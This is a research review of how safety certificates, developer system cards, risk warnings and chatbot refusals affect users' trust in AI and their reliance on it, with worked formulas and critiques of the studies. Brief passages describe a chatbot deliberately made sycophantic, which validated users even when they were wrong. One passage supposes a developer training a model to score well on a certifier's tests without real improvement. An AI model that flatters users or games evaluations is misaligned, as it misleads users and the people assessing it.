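After people had used the system, its reliability was the strongest predictor of both trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either. This suggests that people will correct a mistaken first impression if they can use the system themselves.

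However, participants felt more let down when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust. Psychologists call this an expectation violation. OwnYourAI concludes that an unreliable certified system erodes trust more severely. This could mean that trust falls further or that it ends up lower, and trust can fall further without ending up lower if it started higher.

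Suppose one user expects a certified chatbot to be right 90% of the time and another expects an uncertified one to be right 80% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Each gives this initial expectation as much weight as 20 answers' worth of experience. If they average it with what they see, then:

new expectation = (20 × initial expectation + correct answers seen) / (20 + answers seen)

Both users now see 20 answers, of which only 12 are correct. The first user's expectation falls from 90% to 75%, and the second's falls from 80% to 70%. The certificate led to a bigger fall, but the first user still expects more of her chatbot than the second does. After 180 answers with the same error rate, their expectations would be 63% and 62%, so the certificate would hardly affect them.

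A failed certified system can end up less trusted than a failed uncertified one only if the user does something other than average the evidence. For example, she might decide that the company or the certifier misled her and discount everything else she has heard from them. OwnYourAI reports that disappointment had an indirect effect on trust, which would fit this explanation, but its summary gives no final trust ratings for the four combinations of certificate and reliability. It therefore doesn't show whether trust ended up lower for the failed certified system.

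The certificate still affected reliance. Among people with an unreliable system, those who knew it was certified followed its correct advice more often. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the measure it names, relative AI reliance, doesn't cover whether people reject wrong advice. Researchers normally take the cases where a person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and calculate how often the person switches to the AI's answer, so someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score.

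The summary gives no figure for how often people followed the system's wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the certificate helped them recognise good advice from a poor system or made them more willing to accept all its advice, as the invented safety label in the first section did. The second explanation is at least plausible, because people were less vigilant before use.

People can also correct a first impression only if they notice the mistakes. Participants in the bacteria experiment evidently noticed enough of them for reliability to affect their trust, but the woman with the ibuprofen may not notice hers. If the tablet raises her blood pressure slightly, she probably won't feel it, and she may count the episode as another good answer from a safety-tested chatbot. That would increase her trust when it ought to reduce it. Developers also replace their models, sometimes several times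 within the three-year life of a label, so what she learns about one version may not apply to the next.

### When a label is good evidence

People are right to trust labelled systems more if those systems are better than unlabelled ones, but a label doesn't guarantee that they are. In a 2011 study, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by the organisation TRUSTe for their handling of privacy were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without its certificate.

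His explanation was adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to check whether websites deserved its certificate, so dubious websites could get one about as easily as honest websites. Dubious websites also had more reason to want one, because a well-known, reputable business doesn't need a certificate to win customers. As a result, certificates went disproportionately to websites that users should have avoided.

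Whether a label is good evidence depends on how common it is among good and bad products:

odds that a labelled product is sound = odds that any product is sound × (share of sound products with the label / share of unsound products with the label)

The label is a reason for trust if the ratio in brackets is above 1 and a reason for suspicion if it is below 1, as it was for TRUSTe.

In a hypothetical market of 100 chatbots, 80 are sound and 20 are not. A quarter of the sound chatbots and half of the unsound ones apply for a label. A lax auditor passes every applicant, while a strict one passes 90% of the sound applicants and 10% of the unsound ones. The last column shows the results if the law requires every chatbot to go through the strict audit.

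| | Lax, voluntary | Strict, voluntary | Strict, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chatbots with a label, of 80 | 20 | 18 | 72 |
| Unsound chatbots with a label, of 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Labelled chatbots that are sound | 67% | 95% | 97% |
| Unlabelled chatbots that are sound | 86% | 76.5% | 31% |

With the lax audit, a user would do better to choose a chatbot without a label. The strict audit reverses this. Unsound companies in this example are twice as likely to apply, so a label is evidence of soundness only if sound applicants are more than twice as likely as unsound ones to pass. In practice, a strict audit would probably also change who applies, since a company that expects to fail has little reason to pay for the attempt.

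In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted unlabelled systems less and were less inclined to use them. The bottom row suggests that this reaction is sensible if the audit is compulsory, because most chatbots without a label would have failed it, but less so if the audit is voluntary, because most of them haven't applied. Even if a voluntary audit is strict, a missing label should reduce a user's confidence only slightly, from 80% to 76.5%, and if the audit is lax, its absence should increase that confidence. New certification schemes are often voluntary and small, so users' suspicion of unlabelled systems could be mostly unfair for a while.

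In a study of 15 experts and 15 lay users, both groups wanted compulsory certification for high-risk systems, along with frequent checks and testing in real conditions, according to another OwnYourAI summary. The experts added that certifiers of medical systems should assess how well a doctor and the AI perform together, not just the AI. That would come much closer to what patients need to know, because a system could be right 90% of the time and still do harm if doctors tended to follow it in the other 10%.

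*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave when the information about quality is true. The study used a small artificial market in which some AI systems were "lemons", an economist's word for products with hidden faults. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, including deciding whether a hotel review was deceptive. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems.

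Each of the ten systems had one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The researchers varied how many systems were lemons and which scores participants saw. Some participants saw no scores, some saw only accuracy, and another group saw both scores in a market with many lemons.

Without scores, people delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. People learned only a little from experience over the 10 rounds. This result is less encouraging than that of the bacteria experiment, and it may be closer to the situation of someone choosing among many chatbots, because using one teaches them little about the others.

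Seeing only the systems' accuracy helped people considerably. They delegated about as often as before but chose better systems, which was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit shrank when lemons dominated the market. A study that measured only overall trust in AI might have missed the improvement in people's choices.

The people who saw both scores avoided the lemons but still used good systems too little. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems with a 90% chance of being right, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been averse to risk.

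These scores were more helpful than a typical certificate. They measured the system's performance on the task at hand, and participants had no reason to doubt them because the researchers ran the market. A label for privacy and fair treatment wouldn't help anyone choose the system most likely to spot a deceptive review. The experiment therefore offers reasonably good support for certifying accuracy on particular tasks, but much weaker support for general marks of trustworthiness.

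Experience in other industries also suggests that what a certifier measures matters. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led more customers to choose the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also led to risk selection, where providers improve their figures by avoiding difficult patients. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the certifier's test questions without improving it much elsewhere.

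### Developers' own claims

Chatbot users are more likely to see a developer's claims than a certificate. The developer writes the system card, chooses most of the tests in it and decides how to describe the results, so in auditing terms it is mostly a first-party assessment, although outside testers sometimes contribute. Independent auditors would have less reason to flatter the model, but Scharowski and colleagues cite the objection that companies often deny them access to internal information. Internal auditors have that access, but companies typically don't publish their findings, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone acted on them. A system card at least makes some of the findings public.

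It is not obvious what a lay reader would learn from one. She could easily take the 98.76% in the card for Claude Opus 4.1 to mean that the model is 98.76% safe. But that figure is for harmful requests, and the woman with the ibuprofen isn't making one, so it hardly concerns her. A careful reader would benefit from OpenAI's warning about its error rates for GPT-6 Astra, but anyone who sees only a headline figure in a news story would probably miss it. (A later section covers how far such scores are valid in the first place.)

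Scharowski and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can make informed decisions about trust from technical documents like these. If so, system cards reach most people indirectly, through launch posts, journalists and friends who follow the subject. Qualifications tend to get lost along the way, so a result on deliberately difficult prompts may reach users as the claim that this is the safest model yet.

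Economists argue that companies might disclose honestly without being forced to. Suppose disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it. The company with the best product publishes its results, and buyers suspect the silent companies of hiding something. The second-best company then gains by publishing too, and so on down the line, until only the worst stays silent. This process, called unravelling, would make certificates almost unnecessary.

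AI companies don't fit these assumptions very well. Most users can't verify a safety result, and they don't know which tests a company could have reported but didn't, so a list of good results gives them no reason to suspect that others are missing. Erlei and colleagues write that sellers in other markets disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and make information needlessly complicated. They expect the same of AI suppliers, who can highlight favourable test results while saying little about limitations and safety risks. A user therefore can't infer much from the existence of a system card, although this doesn't mean that any particular card is dishonest, and the published cards do contain some unflattering results.

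No published experiment seems to have shown chatbot users a system card, or a safety claim based on one, and then recorded which answers they accepted. Estimates of how developers' claims affect reliance are therefore largely guesswork. Researchers could test the effect without much difficulty by telling half of the participants that the chatbot had passed its developer's safety tests, giving everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and comparing how often each group accepted the right ones and the wrong ones.

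The research on certificates gives some reasons to expect developers' safety claims to have only a small effect on trust. If people give little weight to self-certification, they may also discount a company's praise of its own model, and those who already assume that safeguards exist won't learn anything new from it. But Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal increased trust among people who trusted its issuer. A company's claims may therefore most affect users who already like the company, who probably have the least need to trust its chatbot more.

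It is also unclear how a public safety failure would affect trust in a company that had advertised its caution. The research on expectation violations suggests that users would feel especially let down. But Lee and See cited evidence that trust based on someone's motives is fairly robust, so users who believe a company means well might forgive it. Polls before and after such a failure could help settle this if they asked the same people about the company's safety claims, not just about AI in general. There don't seem to be any such polls.

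*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, tested labels disclosing that an AI system was sycophantic, or prone to flattery. The labels reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

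## How warnings about risk change trust and behaviour

Labels on flattering chatbots are a kind of risk disclosure, a message telling users how a system can fail or harm them. Most chatbot users see much vaguer disclosures, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" under the text box. Detailed warnings can reduce the trust people report. It is less clear whether they change behaviour, partly because some researchers measured only attitudes and others ran experiments that could easily have missed a modest change.

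### What detailed warnings do to stated trust

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a much more detailed warning, presented on a set of cards. They recruited 500 American adults online, of whom 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through the cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

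The cards came in four versions. They covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, though both used health examples. Each type came with or without extra cards on why models fail, for instance because they generate text from probabilities and can't easily trace where a statement came from. Everyone then read the same five ChatGPT conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards, they rated on five-point scales their trust in AI for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use it.

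Average trust was 3.13 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who saw the cards. Zhou and colleagues express such differences as Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the ordinary spread between people:

d = (average with the warning − average without it) / standard deviation

The result here was −0.45. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time a randomly chosen person who saw the cards would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't. If the cards had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

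| Comparison | Effect on trust (d) | Effect on confidence in deciding when to use AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Cards explaining why models fail, compared with cards that don't | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) |

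The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. The effect of explaining why models fail is borderline, since the main test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071) but a rougher check just reached it.

Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would make people more confident about when to use AI. The interval in the first row rules out more than a tiny increase, which is fairly strong evidence against that prediction. Confidence was already high with the disclaimer alone, at 3.97 out of 5. An increase would not obviously have been good, because someone who learns that her chatbot is worse than she thought may reasonably become less sure when to use it. In the group that saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident.

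The cards reduced trust most among people with low AI literacy, which brought their trust closer to everyone else's. Among people with high AI literacy, the cards were associated with greater confidence. People who don't much enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. These results come from ten exploratory tests, three of which were significant. Only the link between literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the literacy score was based on just two questions.

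The effect also depended on the task. Zhou and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be using a chatbot and using a traditional search engine for each of five purposes. The cards shifted preferences away from the chatbot for medical questions (d = −0.29) and for help with managing a condition (−0.30). They made little difference for emotional companionship (−0.07), the only purpose for which people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. The woman with the ibuprofen had a medical question, so she might have used a search engine instead if she had seen cards like these.

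However, nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer. The trust questionnaire asked whether people would act on a chatbot's advice, and those ratings fell too, but people may act differently when they actually have a sore back. The people who saw the cards had also just rated how important each risk was and written a reflection on them. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and few real users would read that much before typing a question. The experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself, because every group got some kind of warning.

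### Warnings that people miss or take as reassurance

People's existing beliefs about AI can weaken the effect of a warning. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*. In a laboratory, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers said that an AI would adjust the pace of the task in response to signs of stress, but no such AI existed. They told 33 participants that the system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and told the other 31 the opposite.

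People who read a negative description of the AI and people who read a positive one both expected to do better with it. They also did slightly better when they believed it was on, answering 90.1% of trials correctly instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues conclude that negative descriptions don't change expectations, but the group that read the negative description rated the system's benefit an estimated 0.46 points lower on a seven-point scale than the other group did. The 95% interval runs from a full point lower to very slightly higher, so the experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

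Their online replication suggests that the description does have an effect if people understand it. All 90 participants read the negative version, but 46 of them had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those 46 had average expectations of 4.59, compared with 5.11 for the rest, on a scale where 4 is neutral. They were still mildly optimistic about a system that they had been told made others perform worse. A line under a text box probably gets less attention than either group gave the description. But the task had little in common with asking a chatbot for advice, so the effect may not be the same size there.

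Information about a system's limits can also go with higher trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an image classifier (not a chatbot) that looks for skin cancer. Beforehand, one group got little information about the system, and three groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

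Trust in the predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 in the group that saw both the examples and the demonstration and 0.67 in the group with little information. The demonstration may have looked like candour, which Mayer and colleagues would count as evidence of integrity. But trust didn't differ significantly between the group that saw the demonstration and the group that saw only the examples, so the extra trust may have come from knowing more about the system.

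Ventura and colleagues argue that the predictions people saw mattered more than what they learnt in the introduction. On average, which set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the system's performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. That comparison is misleading because the system's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given every prediction the same rating. For trust itself, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%. Participants never found out which predictions were right, so it isn't surprising that their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases.

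### Whether people act differently

The experiment on flattering chatbots came closer to measuring behaviour, because participants had a real conversation and then said what they ought to do. Each person discussed a dispute from their own life, such as one about excluding someone. They exchanged eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout, in one of three versions:

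- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and say they were less likely to use it again. After the chat, participants also rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, put things right or change something about themselves. A successful warning would make people less sure they were in the right and more willing to repair the relationship.

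| Banner | Belief that they were in the right (d) | Intention to repair the relationship (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these six effects is statistically significant, which could mean either that the banners had no effect worth caring about or that the experiment wasn't precise enough to find one. To separate these possibilities, the researchers decided in advance on a smallest effect size of interest, d = 0.15. This is a very modest effect, at which a randomly chosen person with the banner would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 54% of the time. The researchers would count a banner as ineffective only if its interval excluded an improvement that large.

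Only two of the six results meet that standard, the effects of the basic and impact banners on people's intention to repair the relationship. The intervals for the other four reach or pass an improvement of 0.15, so they are compatible with no effect and with one the researchers would have considered worthwhile. The title, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, is therefore a bit too strong. The contrast between perception and influence is also smaller than the title implies. The impact banner reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09, which wasn't.

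Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, observed what people did, but with a far smaller sample. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two drafts that Google's Gemini had written about papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, participants could question a chatbot that gave ordinary citations. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the chatbot's answers into claims, matches them to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answers left out. Although PaperTrail is a checking tool rather than a warning label, it gives users much more detail about a model's failings than a label could.

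Trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail (d = 0.44). To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how much of the draft people left alone, ignoring very common words:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that someone left the model's text unchanged. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, so people who had become more suspicious of the model did not edit its text more.

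With only 26 people, though, a comparison like this has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, and a lower chance for smaller effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in reliance. The measure is also crude, because someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct will leave it unchanged, as will someone who never read it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the final texts. They also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, for reasons such as gibberish answers and a slow system that kept people from engaging with it.

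The gap between trust and behaviour may arise partly because a small change in trust should produce an even smaller change in behaviour. When the NASA researchers had ordinary citations, those who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57. If trust caused all of that link, a warning that reduced trust by 0.15 standard deviations would change behaviour by only about 0.57 × 0.15 = 0.09 standard deviations. The two explicit banners changed people's belief that they were in the right by close to that amount, but detecting such a small effect reliably would take about 2,000 people per group, and the flattery experiment had around 650. This calculation is only a rough guide because the correlation comes from 26 people doing a different task.

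### A disclaimer that changed behaviour

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that a disclaimer can change what people do. Its 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which might be good or bad. They could earn a bonus for correct answers.

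Participants saw plain advice, advice with a disclaimer, advice with highlighting on words the model was uncertain about, or guidance that left out the direct answer. The three changes reduced over-reliance, but generally by making people take less advice overall, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Each person answered just two of those, so generalising from them to long-term chatbot use would be risky.

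Taking less advice of every kind would often do the woman with the ibuprofen more harm than good. Suppose that 80 of her chatbot's 100 answers are correct and that a warning lowers her acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. She then rejects 8 correct answers and 2 wrong ones that she would otherwise have accepted. The warning helps her only if accepting a wrong answer harms her more than four times as much as missing a correct one. That might be true for drug interactions, but probably not for most of what she asks.

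### Why trust could fall without a change in behaviour

One possible reason is that a warning describes the chatbot in general, while a user has to decide whether to trust a single answer. A user who learns that some answers are wrong still doesn't know whether this one is. If so, more specific warnings should work better. Zhou and colleagues tested part of this idea. Their health-specific cards reduced trust further, but the cards didn't assess particular answers, and the study didn't measure behaviour.

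Bo and colleagues' highlighting is a better test, because it marked doubtful words in the advice itself. Of the three changes they tried, it had the least effect on reliance. Users may not have known how to interpret it, since it showed the model's uncertainty about which word came next, not about whether a statement was true. Wording matched to the model's confidence may work better. It helped people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment recorded their estimates rather than their actions. Being specific may therefore help if users can understand the signal.

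People may also lack a practical way to check. In their comments on the cards, Zhou's participants often said they should be careful and verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. Bo's results fit this explanation. A person can reread an LSAT question and look for a flaw in the advice, but can't count beans that are out of sight. The two tasks differed in many other ways, though, so the results aren't a test of the explanation.

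PaperTrail comes closest to a direct test because it gave people a way to check individual claims. But participants had only about 20 minutes for each task, and many complained that the system was slow. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them depend on the AI more. They also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary version. The result suggests that a way to check claims helps little when it takes too much effort to use, but it doesn't show what people would do with a faster tool and more time.

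A third explanation is that the conversation itself persuades people, whatever they think of the chatbot. The flattery study suggests that a warning affects people's deliberate judgment of the system, while flattery works by making them feel understood and validated. The banners did not measurably reduce that feeling. The study also cites earlier work in which flattery continued to influence people who recognised that it was insincere. Zhou's finding on companionship also supports this explanation, since the cards hardly affected that use, which depends most on feeling heard.

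None of this tests the explanation, because everyone in the flattery experiment talked to the same flattering model. A proper test would give some participants a neutral chatbot and measure how much a banner reduced the difference between the two chatbots' effects. It would also show how much the flattering model influenced people without a banner. It probably had some influence, since earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair conflicts.

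People may also accept a warning but assume it applies to someone else. One of Zhou's participants wasn't worried for themselves because they already knew about the risks, but was concerned for other people. Another thought a paid subscription might explain why their own chatbot gave better answers than the ones on the cards. None of these experiments tested whether a more personal warning would work. A researcher could try one based on the user's own record, such as telling a user that they had accepted 16 of the last 20 wrong answers. This would be harder for a developer, who would first have to know which answers were wrong.

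## How users react when a model refuses

Unlike a warning, which a user can ignore, a refusal leaves the user without an answer, and people generally dislike this. They give refusals low ratings and vote against them when another model has answered. With several older models, users were also less likely to send another message after a refusal. The reason for the dislike is less clear. Models may word refusals badly and refuse the wrong things, or people may dislike being refused even when the refusal is right.

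### How people rate different refusals

In 2024, Wester, Schrills and colleagues had roughly 105 people rate different ways of denying a request. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones, according to a summary in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a wider range of responses on 480 Americans. Each person saw a chatbot's responses to eight neutral-sounding questions, along with a motive to imagine having. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, was either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes to turn against certain groups. The researchers used GPT-4o to write five kinds of response to each question:

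- A direct refusal declines and says nothing more.
- An explained refusal gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers something related.
- Partial compliance gives general information without the specifics, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance answers the question.

A partially compliant chatbot might respond to the request for jokes by saying that lasting jokes tend to rely on wordplay and surprise, and that knock-knock jokes have been popular for generations. It wouldn't actually tell one. (This example is invented.)

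The table shows estimated average ratings out of 7, calculated from the regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

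Adding an explanation to a refusal recovered about 22% of the satisfaction lost by not answering, and partial compliance recovered about 59%. But partial compliance gives people some of what they asked for, so it is more than a politer refusal.

People also rated partial compliance about as transparent as an explained refusal, although it conceals that the chatbot is holding something back. They probably couldn't tell what was missing. This could be a problem for the woman with the ibuprofen, who might take a vague paragraph about painkillers and blood pressure for a complete answer. She would be less annoyed than if the chatbot had refused, but she might also be less likely to ask a pharmacist. A chatbot could avoid this by saying what it has left out, though that might cost it some of the goodwill. (A later section covers training models to give safe partial answers.)

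Zheng and colleagues conclude that the type of response matters far more than the user's motive. Of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness that other factors didn't explain, the type of response explained 21.9% and the motive 0.04%. The type of response also explained 51.6% of the variation in how far people thought the chatbot had complied, which mainly confirms that they noticed the difference between responses.

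The 0.04% is a bit misleading because a malicious motive made people rate full answers as less appropriate and most refusals as more appropriate, so its effects nearly cancelled out. Whether the response suited the motive is a better measure, but it still explained only 1.3%.

The paper also reports that people reacted more negatively to refusals when they had a malicious motive, but its figures don't support this. The regression behind the claim has separate terms for the response, the motive, their combination, and whether the response suited the motive. The response and the motive together determine whether they match, so there is no unique way to divide the effect among these terms. But the terms still add up to a unique predicted rating for each combination. According to these predictions, people were about 0.7 points more satisfied with a direct refusal when the motive was malicious,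 and rated it about 1.1 points more ethically appropriate. Their ratings of partial compliance hardly depended on the motive.

People seem to have accepted outright refusals somewhat more when the purpose was bad, but they still rated a full answer to a malicious request as more appropriate than any refusal. The questions were things like how vaccines work, and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content. An accurate description of vaccines would do little to help someone write a misleading speech. Participants also only imagined having these motives. The experiment is good evidence about which responses people prefer to harmless-looking questions, but it can't show how someone reacts when a model refuses a dangerous request that they really want answered.

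Nahar and colleagues compared refusals with the confident wrong answers that a cautious model is supposed to avoid. They asked 599 people to each rate 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others were deliberately false. Four of the five groups also saw refusals, which either said only "I'm unable to answer that question" or added that the system had found too little or conflicting information. The refusals were about the limits of the system's knowledge, so they didn't imply that the user had asked for something improper.

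People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with wrong answers, and least with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations made rare refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. People with a strong need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused.

These ratings don't show that a wrong answer is better for users than a refusal. Participants didn't act on the answers, so they had no reason to consider the harm a mistake could do. If the woman with the ibuprofen knew that an answer about her tablets was wrong, she would surely prefer a refusal. The questions also had known answers, and some participants may have felt that a competent chatbot would have answered them.

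Real refusals often include more moral judgment than the ones in these experiments. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and several older ones. Most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds, describing the request as harmful, illegal or wrong. A refusal can instead cite the developer's rules or a lack of ability, which puts less blame on the user. But the models often softened their refusals by offering or providing a safer alternative. Li and colleagues didn't ask users what they thought, and Zheng and colleagues didn't compare ethical reasons with other reasons, so it is still a guess that moralising makes refusals less popular.

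### Votes against refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. The classifier distinguished safety refusals (Pasch calls them ethical refusals) from technical refusals, where the model's stated reason was a lack of information or ability, and from disclaimers, where the model mentioned a concern but still attempted the task.

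| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Safety disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The 8% is easy to misread because many comparisons were ties, presumably often because both models refused. Excluding ties, safety refusals won about 14% of the time and normal responses about 52%. Against a normal response, a safety refusal won only 4% of all comparisons.

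Responses with safety disclaimers did about as well as normal responses overall, but this was partly because some of the responses they were compared with were refusals. They won only 27% of comparisons with normal responses. Even so, people were much happier with a model that voiced a concern and then helped than with one that only voiced it.

Arena votes don't measure trust. Trust concerns what a user expects from a model when she has something to lose, but a vote compares two responses she has already seen, and she loses nothing by choosing badly. She could vote for the model that answered because she wanted an answer, yet trust the one that refused more with her medical questions. She could also vote for an answer she doesn't believe if the other model gave none. Many Arena users are probably there to test what models can do, and a refusal is a dull result for them.

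Votes are more useful for predicting which model people would choose. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes to study how moderation policies affect models' market shares. But someone who votes against a refusal may keep using the model that refused, so researchers also need to look at what people do after voting.

### Whether people send another message

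It would be misleading to compare users whose requests were refused with users whose requests were answered, because they asked for different things. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue the conversation whatever the model says. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), avoids this problem by using the randomness of chatbots. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another.

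The method works like this:

1. Take a log of conversations with one model, and keep those whose first message gets at least a slightly raised score from an automatic moderation tool.
2. Use another language model to judge whether the first response was a refusal. Record whether the user then sent another message.
3. Convert each first message into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content, so that software can find near-identical prompts.
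4. Match refused prompts with near-identical ones that the model answered, and compare how often users continued. In one log, the same request for an episode of a cartoon series appeared in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and answered once.
5. Make a second estimate from all the conversations, including those without a close match.

The second estimate is the main one, and it relies on two predictions. One is e, the probability that the model refuses a given prompt. The other is m₀, the probability that the user would send another message if the model answered. With Y equal to 1 if the user did send one and 0 if not, the effect of a refusal is:

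effect = [Σ(refused) (Y − m₀) − Σ(answered) (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)] / number refused

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with a prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The second sum compares the same kind of prediction with what users did when the model did answer, giving most weight to prompts it was likely to refuse. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right result if either the predictions of refusal or the predictions of continuation are right.

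For one of the refused cartoon requests, m₀ was 0.293 and the user left, so the conversation adds −0.293 to the first sum. In the conversation where the model answered, m₀ was 0.371 and e was 0.497, but that user left too. This suggests the predictions were too high for such prompts, so the second part of the formula adds about 0.37 back. Because both users left, comparing only these two conversations would have shown no difference.

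There is an inconsistency in the paper at this point. Kireyev says that the method measures the effect on conversations where the model refused, and the formula above, which comes from a worked example in an appendix, does that. But the main text has a different formula, the usual one for the average effect over all the conversations, including those where the model answered:

m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − T)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

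Here m₁ is the predicted probability of another message after a refusal, and T is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered. According to another appendix, this second formula produced the results. The two formulas can give different results if refusals discourage users more on some prompts than on others. The worked example reproduces the published result for its log, −13.39 points, so the formula in the main text is probably wrong. Kireyev has released the code, which should show which formula was used.

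Both formulas assume that there is no hidden confounder, meaning that nothing besides a prompt's content and moderation score affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. The assumption could fail if the list of numbers did not capture a sign that a prompt was a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The model might refuse because of that sign, and people who write jailbreaks may be unusually persistent.

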